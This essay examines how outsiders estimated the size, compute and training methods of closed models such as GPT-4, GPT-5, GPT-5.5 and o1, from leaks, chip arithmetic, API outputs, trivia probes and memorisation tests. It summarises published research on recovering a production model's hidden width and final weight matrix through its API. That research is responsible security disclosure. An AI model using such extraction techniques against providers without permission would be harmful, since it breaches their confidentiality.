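The Chinchilla estimate looks much better as an estimate of active parameters, since 400 billion is only 1.4 times 277 billion. Altman's remark in 2021 that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 could likewise refer to total or active parameters. If the leak is right, GPT-4 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used only 1.6 times as many for each token.

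### Working out the training compute

The leaked numbers are enough to calculate GPT-4's training compute with both of the standard formulas. Counting operations gives:

6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

According to the leaked text, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation. An A100's peak speed is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so these hardware figures imply a total between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leaked text's own total, in LMU Munich's *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, was 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

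Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it calculated from the training hardware and duration. This estimate's agreement with the leak adds little evidence, because the two may share sources. Epoch AI took its inputs from second-hand reports, and its comparison of data centers, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), uses the same training duration as the leak, 90 to 100 days.

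Still, the numbers are consistent enough that careless invention is unlikely. Someone who made up the parameter count, token count, chip count and duration separately would probably have arrived at two quite different totals for the computation used. A competent forger could have made them match, as could an analyst who knew some of the numbers and calculated the rest. The text that LMU Munich reproduced does contain one slip. It says that GPT-4 needs 560 "TFLOPs", or trillion operations, each time it runs, but with 280 billion active parameters, one token should take about 560 billion operations, a thousand times fewer.

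The cost is less certain than the compute. The chips would have run for 54 to 60 million hours in total, so $63 million works out to little more than $1 per chip-hour. At the $1.50 that Patel had used in January, the run would have cost $81–90 million. Fortune (2023) mentioned a reported cost of $100 million. When someone asked Altman at an MIT event that April whether GPT-4 had cost that much, he replied that it was more, but did not say what he was counting. The $63 million covered only the final run, so salaries, data and failed experiments could easily account for the difference.

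### How speed and price pointed to a mixture of experts

Anyone could check one of the arguments in the SemiAnalysis account. To produce each token, a chip must read from memory every parameter the model uses for it, which limits how fast the model can generate text. Patel and Wong calculated that even eight H100s, the successors of the A100, could not run a dense model with 1 trillion parameters at 33 tokens a second, the rate they thought would satisfy the fastest readers. An average reader needs about 8 tokens a second. Yet OpenAI was generating text at human reading speed on the older A100s, and charging only $0.06 per 1,000 tokens.

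The leaked design would explain this. Eight A100s can together read about 16 terabytes a second. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes up 3.6 terabytes, so the chips could read it and produce a token only four or five times a second, which is too slow for most people. The 277 billion active parameters take up 0.55 terabytes, which allows up to 29 tokens a second. According to the leak, OpenAI ran GPT-4 on 128 chips, split into 16 groups of eight that each handled some of the layers. A token has to pass through the groups in turn, so the extra chips add memory but don't speed up a single answer.

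But speed and price alone do not show that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. A dense model with 300 billion parameters would have been about as fast and as cheap. Patel and Wong could rule that out only because they already believed, from their sources, that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters. From speed and price, an outsider could have estimated at most the number of active parameters, and only with assumptions about the chips, the number of bytes per parameter and whether OpenAI was selling at a loss. A mixture of experts also gains less speed when it serves many users at once, because their tokens need different experts and the chips end up reading most of the model.

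SemiAnalysis therefore deserves credit for explaining why OpenAI would have chosen this design. The total, the number of experts and the amount of training data came from leaks, and the explanation does not make them more reliable.

### Nvidia's "GPT-MoE"

Many people thought Nvidia had confirmed the leak in March 2024. At its annual conference, the company showed a slide listing a model called "GPT-MoE" (for "mixture of experts") with 1.8 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's latest state-of-the-art model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters, according to the transcript in *Think in Context*. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reported this as a statement about GPT-4. Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia, then wrote "GPT-4-1.8T" in a post about the new chips. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE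 might be GPT-4* (2024) quoted the post but noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the figure.

Nvidia was in a good position to know. It had supplied OpenAI since 2016, when Huang personally delivered the company's first AI supercomputer, and its engineers help large customers run their models efficiently. But the SemiAnalysis figures had been public for eight months, and Nvidia needed a realistic large model for its comparisons even if OpenAI had told it nothing. Nvidia's technical article *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* uses an example model with 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, the same figures as in the leak, but never calls it GPT-4.

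Huang's words suggest that at least some of his information was second-hand. He said that training had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 chips, the same number as in the leak. He put the training compute at "30 billion quadrillion" operations, as ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* also reported. That is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the leaked total, but he seems to have reached it differently, by multiplying 1.8 trillion parameters by "several trillion tokens". A dense model of that size would need about 3 trillion tokens to match his figure, at the usual 6 operations per parameter per token. The leak described a mixture of experts trained on 13 trillion tokens. Huang's calculation, which he called "CEO math", is poor evidence for either version.

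The slide makes the 1.8 trillion figure somewhat more likely, mainly because Huang publicly attributed it to OpenAI and OpenAI did not object. However, the slide is not a disclosure by anyone responsible for the model.

As of late 2026, no official figure for GPT-4's parameters, training data or compute is known to have been released. One possible source was the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed against the company in 2024, which produced a great deal of internal correspondence. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) drew on thousands of pages of unsealed evidence. But the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so neither side had much reason to introduce the number of experts in GPT-4. The 100-trillion-parameter claim can be scored as wrong, but the SemiAnalysis account, though probably close to the truth, can't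 yet be scored.

### Seven months between training and release

OpenAI was more open about timing. It disclosed in March 2023 that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and that the company had since been testing the model and making it safer.

Outsiders predicted GPT-4's release date better than its size. Feldman's estimate of "several years" was too long, as GPT-4 came out 19 months after he spoke, but by 2022 rumours on Twitter gave the date as early 2023. Few people outside OpenAI and its partners seem to have realised that the model already existed. In January 2023 even Patel, who was unusually well informed, was writing about techniques that OpenAI "will use" in GPT-4. ChatGPT ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 when it appeared in November 2022. Anyone who took it as OpenAI's best work made the same mistake as the professionals who studied AlphaGo's October games, because OpenAI had surpassed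 GPT-3.5 three months earlier.

According to Tech Monitor, Altman said in a January interview that OpenAI would release technology "much more slowly than people would like". This was as consistent with OpenAI still training a model as with it holding back a finished one.

### GPT-5 and the end of the hundredfold steps

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the estimate for GPT-4 is right, its training took nearly 70 times as much. People who followed the field generally rounded the increase per generation to a hundredfold, which implied about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. Many also expected GPT-5 soon, some as early as November 2023.

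OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The following month, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was very likely trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI had estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about three times GPT-4's. If both judgments are right, the extrapolation for GPT-5 was more than 30 times too high.

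In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer improves its behaviour and its skill at particular tasks. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most developers used roughly 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training "reasoning" models then made post-training much more productive, so that a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

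The new methods let OpenAI use less compute, but applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 could have produced something better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to do this. Post-training at that scale takes many experiments, which are slower on a large model, and people first have to design good training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 for nearly two years.

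The explanation is plausible, but it is an outside estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of a tenfold saving relies on limited data and varies with the test. The conclusion covers only the final training run. Epoch AI used press reports of OpenAI's projected spending to estimate that OpenAI's bill for research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used a larger model to write some of GPT-5's training text, even the figure for the final run depends on whether one counts that model's training.

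The extrapolation failed because OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models, which past training runs could not have revealed. A chip shortage was not the cause, since Epoch AI estimated that xAI, Musk's AI company, had used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. Version numbers were also a poor guide, because OpenAI could call any model GPT-5. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at GPT-5. Even if OpenAI had released it under that name, training compute would have grown about threefold from GPT-4 instead of a hundredfold.

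Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total. Further gains would then again require much bigger runs, so Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The model is now out, but checking the forecast would require knowing GPT-6's training compute, a figure OpenAI withheld for GPT-4.

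## Estimating closed models from their answers, 2021–2026

Most estimates of GPT-4's size came from leaks or from arithmetic about chips. But OpenAI and its rivals also sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to a model and receive its reply. Since 2021, outsiders have used these replies to estimate the size of closed models and to identify models offered under unfamiliar names. They have measured one internal dimension exactly, but total size has been much harder to estimate. For one 2026 model, the same questions gave estimates from 1.5 trillion to 9.7 trillion parameters, depending on how analysts scored the answers.

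### Matching scores with the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper described eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave their scores on dozens of tests. The company then sold access to four models, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without stating their sizes. In 2021 EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, ran all four on some of the same tests and looked for the model in the paper with the closest scores to each.

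In one of the tests, LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the right word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing evenly among four words.

| Model sold | Its perplexity | Closest published model | Perplexity of that model | Perplexity of the next size up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
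| Ada | 9.95 | 350 million | 9.09 | 6.53 |
| Babbage | 5.58 | 1.3 billion | 5.44 | 4.60 |
| Curie | 4.00 | 6.7 billion | 4.00 | 3.56 |
| Davinci | 2.97 | 175 billion | 3.00 | none |

Most of the other tests gave similar results. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, Curie scored 68.5%, compared with 67.4% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 70.9% for the 13-billion-parameter one. EleutherAI called the match "pretty suggestive" rather than conclusive, because OpenAI was probably still adjusting the models and the test setups were not identical.

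Some academics believed the models were larger. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, repeats figures from one paper that gave Curie 13 billion parameters, Babbage 6.7 billion and Ada 2.7 billion. Together with Davinci, these are the four largest sizes in the GPT-3 paper, so someone may have matched the names to the sizes from largest to smallest. Test scores were already strong evidence against these figures, since Ada's perplexity was more than twice that of the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

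OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers. According to the forum thread, it listed Davinci at 175 billion parameters, Curie at 6.7 billion and Babbage at 1 billion, presumably rounded down from 1.3 billion. The index omitted Ada, but a 2024 measurement supplied its size. EleutherAI was right about all four models. The rival figures were too high by a factor of about 2 for Curie, 5 for Babbage and 8 for Ada.

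EleutherAI could do this because OpenAI had published scores for models of the same design, trained on the same data. OpenAI has not published comparable scores for GPT-4 or its successors.

### Why outputs reveal a model's width

A language model represents the text it has read so far as a list of numbers. Engineers call the length of this list the model's width, or hidden dimension. In its last step the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to produce it next. The calculation is a multiplication by a fixed table of weights:

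scores = W × h

Here h is the internal list, which might contain 4,096 numbers, and W is the table. The result might contain 100,000 scores, but each is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

For example, a toy model might have a width of 2, a vocabulary of three tokens, and weights that make the third score always equal the sum of the other two. If each output is a point in three-dimensional space, all the points lie on one plane, whatever question the model is asked. In the same way, the outputs of a model with a width of 4,096 occupy at most 4,096 of the 100,000 dimensions available. Converting the scores into probabilities, which is what most APIs report, doesn't remove the restriction. An outsider can therefore learn the width by finding out how many dimensions the outputs occupy, without knowing anything about the training.

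Two groups published such measurements in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested their method on six open models. It gave the number of dimensions to within 1 for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then measured the widths of five of the company's models. Ada had a width of 1,024, Babbage 2,048 and a later model, babbage-002, 1,536. The other two were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model ChatGPT then offered free users. OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right but asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the GPT-3 paper, 1,024 and 2,048 are the widths of the models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The measurements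 therefore support EleutherAI's estimates, including the one for Ada, using a different method.

Carlini and colleagues also recovered the entire final weight matrix of Ada and Babbage for less than $20, except for a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the outputs. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of a model.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta separately measured the width of another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and because faulty outputs could only have made the measurement too high. The second reason is good, but the first is weaker, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL, which Carlini and colleagues also tested, has a width of 1,600, and neither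 is a power of two. OpenAI hasn't released the true number, so outsiders can't check the guess.

Finlayson and colleagues then suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, like most known models with a width of 4,096. This estimate is much less certain than the width, because size also depends on the number of layers. In a dense model of the usual design, the number of parameters, excluding the vocabulary tables, is about 12 × layers × width². At a width of 4,096, that gives 6.4 billion parameters with 32 layers and twice as many with 64. They acknowledged that the total could be much larger if the model was a mixture of experts.

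After Carlini and colleagues warned the companies, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the measurement harder or more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested a method designed for these restrictions, which also uses the time a model takes to begin its reply. On 32 open models, the method's average error for width was 23%. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, it estimated the parameter count to within 53%. The restrictions seem to have made outsiders' estimates less exact, but an error of 53% is still small compared with the disagreements over GPT-4.

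### Counting the facts a model remembers

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tried to measure models' total size directly in an April 2026 paper, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. A model can learn the rule for addition instead of storing every sum, but no rule gives the founding year of an obscure college. The model has to store such facts, and its number of parameters limits how many it can hold. If this is right, a model's knowledge of trivia should indicate its size even when better training has made it more capable.

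Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. An easy one asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and a harder one asks when the National Pingtung University of Education was founded. A right answer earned one point, a refusal nothing, and a wrong answer cost a point. Li gave the test to 89 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to the results:

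score = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 0.719. Solving for its parameter count gives nearly 10 trillion. Li's published estimate was 9.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

Because of the logarithm, a score five percentage points higher would multiply the estimated size by 2.2. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was also six times larger than any model Li had used to fit the line.

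Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who reran Li's code, found a more serious problem. Li had written that a model's score at a given level could fall below zero if it gave enough wrong answers, but the code raised all negative scores to zero. This inflated the scores of small models most, because they guess a lot. Without this floor, models under 1 billion parameters scored about −0.39 instead of 0.05, while those above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The fitted line became almost twice as steep, so a ten-point lead implied a model 2.3 times as large, rather than 4.8 times as on Li's line.

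Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. One was which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. After they corrected both problems, the method put GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters. They offered this figure as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices, not as their estimate of the model's size.

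Their figure lies outside Li's 90% range, which accounted for the scatter of open models around the line but not for how the line might change with a different scoring method.

Some of Li's findings held up in every check Benjamin and Lawrence tried. Among open models, recall of obscure facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size and has not improved over time among models of the same size. In mixture-of-experts models, recall follows total parameters more closely than active parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence concluded that the basic idea was sound and worth pursuing more rigorously.

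Li has since revised the paper. The new version no longer penalizes wrong answers, drops 89 questions, and fits the line to 93 open models. When Li left out each of these models in turn and estimated it from the rest, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. That is respectable for open models, but the revision greatly changed the estimates for several closed ones.

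| Model | First version (trillions) | Current version (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Grok-3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The new range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Much of the change in the estimates for other models probably comes from how readily they guess. When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that guesses often gains and a cautious one loses its advantage. At one difficult level, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test doesn't show whether a refusal reflects missing knowledge or learned caution, so Li now treats the figures for cautious models as minimums.

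Grok provides the best available check on Li's estimates. Thompson (2026), who sells estimates of model sizes, reports that Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Li's first estimates were off by a factor of 1.4 for Grok-3 and 1.1 for Grok-4, and the current ones are off by 1.4 and 1.5. These are good estimates, but the two models share a base, so they are closer to one success than two. Musk had given the number five months before Li's paper appeared, although Li did not use it to fit the line. Li's first version put GPT-4 at 666 billion parameters, well below the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion.

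Thompson had published an estimate of 3 trillion parameters for both Grok models before Musk spoke. That result is impressive, but Thompson chose it as an example from a table of more than 800 models and says that private contacts at AI companies inform some entries, so it is a poor guide to the table's general accuracy. Thompson also listed Claude Opus 4.6 at about 5 trillion parameters and counted Li's estimate of 5.3 trillion as a match. Li has since revised that estimate to 1.6 trillion, so the earlier agreement is little evidence for Thompson's figure.

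### Memorised books as a minimum

*Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution appear all over the internet, so almost every large model has seen them many times in training. Larger models remember more of the wording. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 famous texts and counted how often they produced the next word correctly. Four obscure texts served as a comparison.

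Nikolić estimated the sizes of 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, leaving each model out of the calibration used to estimate it. Every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. Mixture-of-experts models were harder to estimate, and for these Nikolić claims only a minimum size. All 16 minimums for open models were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For one model with a trillion parameters, the minimum was 111 billion.

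Among the closed models, Nikolić estimated minimums of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Li's current figures of 1.6 and 1.1 trillion are consistent with these minimums, but the minimums are so low that almost any estimate anyone has made would be. The largest dense model available for comparison had 405 billion parameters, which also kept the minimums down for the biggest models.

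Nikolić concludes more than the results support. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same minimum size, 111 billion parameters, and Nikolić infers from this that OpenAI stopped making its models larger. But the two models could differ in size by a factor of eight if one minimum were as tight as 86% of the model's true size and the other as loose as 11%. Nikolić also exaggerates the disagreement with Li by contrasting a minimum of 12 billion for "GPT Mini" with Li's 137 billion. Li's figure was the bottom of a first range for GPT-5 Mini, with a central estimate of 410 billion. Nikolić had tested different models, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.4 Mini.

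### Why width is exact and size is not

A model's width is a whole number built into its final calculation, and it restricts every output in the same way whatever the model has learned. Collecting more outputs therefore makes the measurement clearer. The outputs don't determine the total number of parameters as directly. Li and Nikolić both infer that total from what a model remembers, which also depends on its training text, its design and how readily it answers. They have to assume that closed models resemble open ones in these respects, and asking more questions can't test that assumption.

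Estimates of GPT-3.5 Turbo's size vary widely. Finlayson and colleagues suggested about 7 billion active parameters, while Nikolić estimated a minimum of 9 billion in total. On Li's current line, the model's score of 62.2% implies roughly 250 billion. These numbers might be compatible if the model is a mixture of experts, and OpenAI may have changed it between the tests, but outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is true.

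A model's size is a poor measure of its ability, even when the size is known accurately. According to Thompson's table, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 53.6% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Fifteen months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open model with only 20.9 billion parameters, which scored 71.5%. GPT-4o's size is unknown, but Thompson estimates it at 200 billion parameters. Li found that GPQA scores for open models of a given size rose by about two percentage points a month. Developers have learned to make models of a given size reason much better, but not hold more facts, so trivia is a better measure of size than reasoning tests.

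### Recognising an unlabelled model

Sometimes outsiders can use a model without knowing which one it is. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, it said only that the underlying OpenAI model was more powerful than ChatGPT's. Many users guessed that it was GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed this on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Like the identification of "Master" as AlphaGo, the guess was fairly easy, since Microsoft had already named the maker and said that the model was new.

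In late April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Its answers named OpenAI as its maker and resembled GPT-4's, and Sam Altman joked online about his soft spot for "gpt2". Users suggested that it was GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or a retrained version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Two models with similar names followed in May. When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, one of its researchers said that the company had been testing a version on the Arena under one of those names. Outsiders were right that the model was new and came from OpenAI but wrong about which product it would become, though they could hardly have guessed a name that OpenAI had not yet used.

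OpenAI's customers missed an earlier change altogether. Those using text-davinci-002 assumed it was a version of GPT-3, as text-davinci-001 had been, and because the name was familiar, they had no reason to ask. They learned that it belonged to a new series, GPT-3.5, only when OpenAI published its model index.

Mistakes can be more informative than style. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to obscure questions. When both models were wrong, models from different companies typically gave the same wrong answer about 5% of the time, while versions of the same underlying model did so 30–55% of the time. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36–50% of its mistakes with models from four developers, and it can't be a copy of all of them. Li thinks Baidu probably trained it on text written by other models. Shared mistakes can therefore come from shared training text as well as a shared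 underlying model, so an outsider who relied on them alone could name the wrong maker.

The space that a model's outputs occupy identifies it much more precisely. Finlayson and colleagues compared copies of one small open model saved at successive points in its training. A full set of output scores from one copy matched only that copy, not those saved just before or after it. Where an API reveals enough about these scores, customers could use this method to check whether a company had quietly replaced a model. The method would not have identified gpt2-chatbot, because outsiders had no GPT-4o outputs to compare it with.

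## Outside theories of OpenAI's Q* and o1

Outsiders can estimate a closed model's size from its answers, but its training method is much harder to infer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Outsiders had been guessing at the method for ten months, since the press reported on an internal project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). The leading theories involved explicit search, in which a program explores many possible lines of reasoning and picks the best, but later evidence pointed to a simpler method.

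### The reports of November 2023

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, The Information and Reuters reported that the company had made a breakthrough before his dismissal. According to the Reuters story, which TechCentral republished, several researchers had sent the board a letter about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. One anonymous source said that Q*, "given vast computing resources", could solve certain mathematical problems. Q* was only at the level of schoolchildren, the source said, but its results had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do.

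The warning letter to OpenAI's board may never have existed. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* noted that The Verge's source said the board had not received one. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) reported that two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same, and added that it was unclear whether anyone had written it. The project itself was probably real, since Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" when The Verge asked him about Q*, as The Decoder reported.

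Outsiders drew different conclusions from these few facts. Hetzner (2023) wrote in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that a system able to solve math problems by itself could be a first step toward AI that surpasses humans. Understanding AI, in *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project*, doubted that Q\* was the crucial breakthrough or a threat to humanity, but thought it might be an important step toward general reasoning. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models at the Allen Institute for AI, called Q\* "much smaller of a leap than people believe".

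The sceptics had good reason to doubt that Q* was a breakthrough. In May 2023 OpenAI had published a system that solved 78% of a sample of problems from MATH, a test much harder than schoolwork. Solving grade-school problems was therefore not a breakthrough in itself, and Q* could be important only for how it solved them.

### Lambert's theory of Q*

Lambert (2023) published the leading technical guess, in *The Q\* hypothesis*, two days after the reports. He started from the name. In reinforcement learning, where a program tries things and learns from the rewards it receives, a "Q-value" estimates the total reward that an action will eventually bring. A\* is a classic algorithm for finding a route through a network. Lambert concluded that OpenAI was combining reinforcement learning with a search over steps of reasoning.

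He proposed that the model explored a tree of such steps. A language model normally writes a single "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps that lead to an answer. In Tree of Thoughts, a method that researchers at Princeton and DeepMind had published that May, the model instead generates several next steps, then several ways to continue from each. A program can then drop the weak branches and pursue the strong ones.

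The program needs a "process reward model", a second model that scores each step, to tell weak branches from strong ones. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, step scores can show where the error is, while a score for the whole answer shows only that it failed. Lambert expected OpenAI to use AI instead of people to score the steps, which would produce a large supply of synthetic training data. The company would then train the language model to favour the steps with high scores. The scoring would also explain the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters story.

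Lambert took the idea of step scores mainly from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper behind the 78% result. OpenAI had paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions for it. Understanding AI reached a similar theory from the same paper and an earlier one from 2021, in which OpenAI had one model write 100 solutions to each school math problem and a second model, called a verifier, choose the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger on its own. Because both theories drew on the same published research, their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

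Understanding AI also used OpenAI's hiring as evidence. In 2023 the company recruited Noam Brown, who had built the first AI to play poker better than any human. That June, Brown wrote that he would try to make the methods used in games "truly general", even if answers became 1,000 times slower and more expensive. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, guessed that Q* was an attempt at planning because OpenAI had "pretty much hired Noam Brown to work on that".

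### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

As late as 2024, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI had not "cracked the code" of reasoning, according to Futurism. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September that year. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the model's ability to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught it to use its chain of thought productively, in a "highly data-efficient" process. The company said o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with "more time spent thinking". The model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one failed.

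On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought but showed users only summaries, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. It did not say what it had rewarded in training or whether the training used a tree of steps.

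Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* links o1 to a project called Strawberry. Brown and Lightman, the first author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had both worked on it. Outsiders had therefore been watching the right people and the right line of research. But OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Strawberry nor Q*, so judging the 2023 theories against o1 means assuming that Q* developed into o1.

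### Search theories after the release

Lambert kept his search theory at first. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that o1 was "doing an online search for the user". He thought o1 was no larger than GPT-4o, yet OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the preview version, including hidden tokens. He guessed that the model wrote and rated several candidates for each step, and that users paid for the discarded ones too. OpenAI had also published a graph showing that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used to answer. Lambert took this to mean that the company could adjust that amount, for example by changing the number of candidates.

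The price was weak evidence, because no competitor yet sold a comparable model and OpenAI could charge far more than its costs. Lambert reported that an OpenAI representative had called o1 a "model" and "not a system", but he thought this description might be incomplete.

Later that year, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, by the computer scientists Rush and Ritter, set out four "suspects" for how o1 worked. One was modelled on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself.

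| Suspect | How the model would learn | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | It writes many solutions and trains on the successful ones | Simple, with good results in earlier work | No evidence that it teaches planning or self-correction |
| Process rewards | A scorer guides its steps, and it trains on the successes | Guidance during reasoning is effective | May not be enough for planning |
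| Search, as in AlphaZero | It explores many branches, then trains both the model and its guide on the results | A famous success in games | Costly and complex, and OpenAI's comments pointed away from it |
| Learning to correct | It starts from a failed solution, finds a correction and trains on the whole sequence | Teaches self-correction and needs only one model | Complex, with little evidence |

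Rush and Ritter worked from published research, conversations with experts, rumours on social media and the wording of OpenAI's description. To them, "reinforcement learning" suggested problems with checkable answers, "chain of thought" suggested that the extra computation went into one stream of text, and "data-efficient" suggested a limited set of problems. They assumed that a single model produced the final answer, so even their theory involving search was mainly about training.

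Researchers who tried to rebuild o1 often gave search a larger role. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap published in December 2024, divided the task into preparing a model, designing rewards, searching for good solutions and learning from them. It described existing open projects as parts or variants of this plan. Two attempts to rebuild o1, Alibaba's Marco-o1 and Microsoft's rStar-Math, used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and focuses mostly on those that have led to good results.

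These systems could perform well. The rStar-Math method raised a model with only 7 billion parameters to 53% on the 2024 AIME, while o1-preview, the first version OpenAI released, scored 45%. But as with RoseTTAFold, a high score doesn't show that a copy works like the original.

### Lambert's retraction

In early December 2024, Lambert changed his mind in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He now thought that o1 wrote one long chain of thought, and that OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. In his view, any "search" happened during training, as the model tried different approaches and learned from the ones that worked.

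His main new argument was that OpenAI's graph could be made without a way to control how long the model's attempts were. Someone could give the model each problem many times, sort the attempts by length and calculate the accuracy of each group. If longer attempts were more often right, the curve would rise even though the model had chosen every length itself.

Lambert also had evidence from an experiment in which his group trained a model with rewards only for correct final answers. When they ran the training for longer than usual, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that". He had previously thought that a model writing one token at a time would be unlikely to catch its own mistakes.

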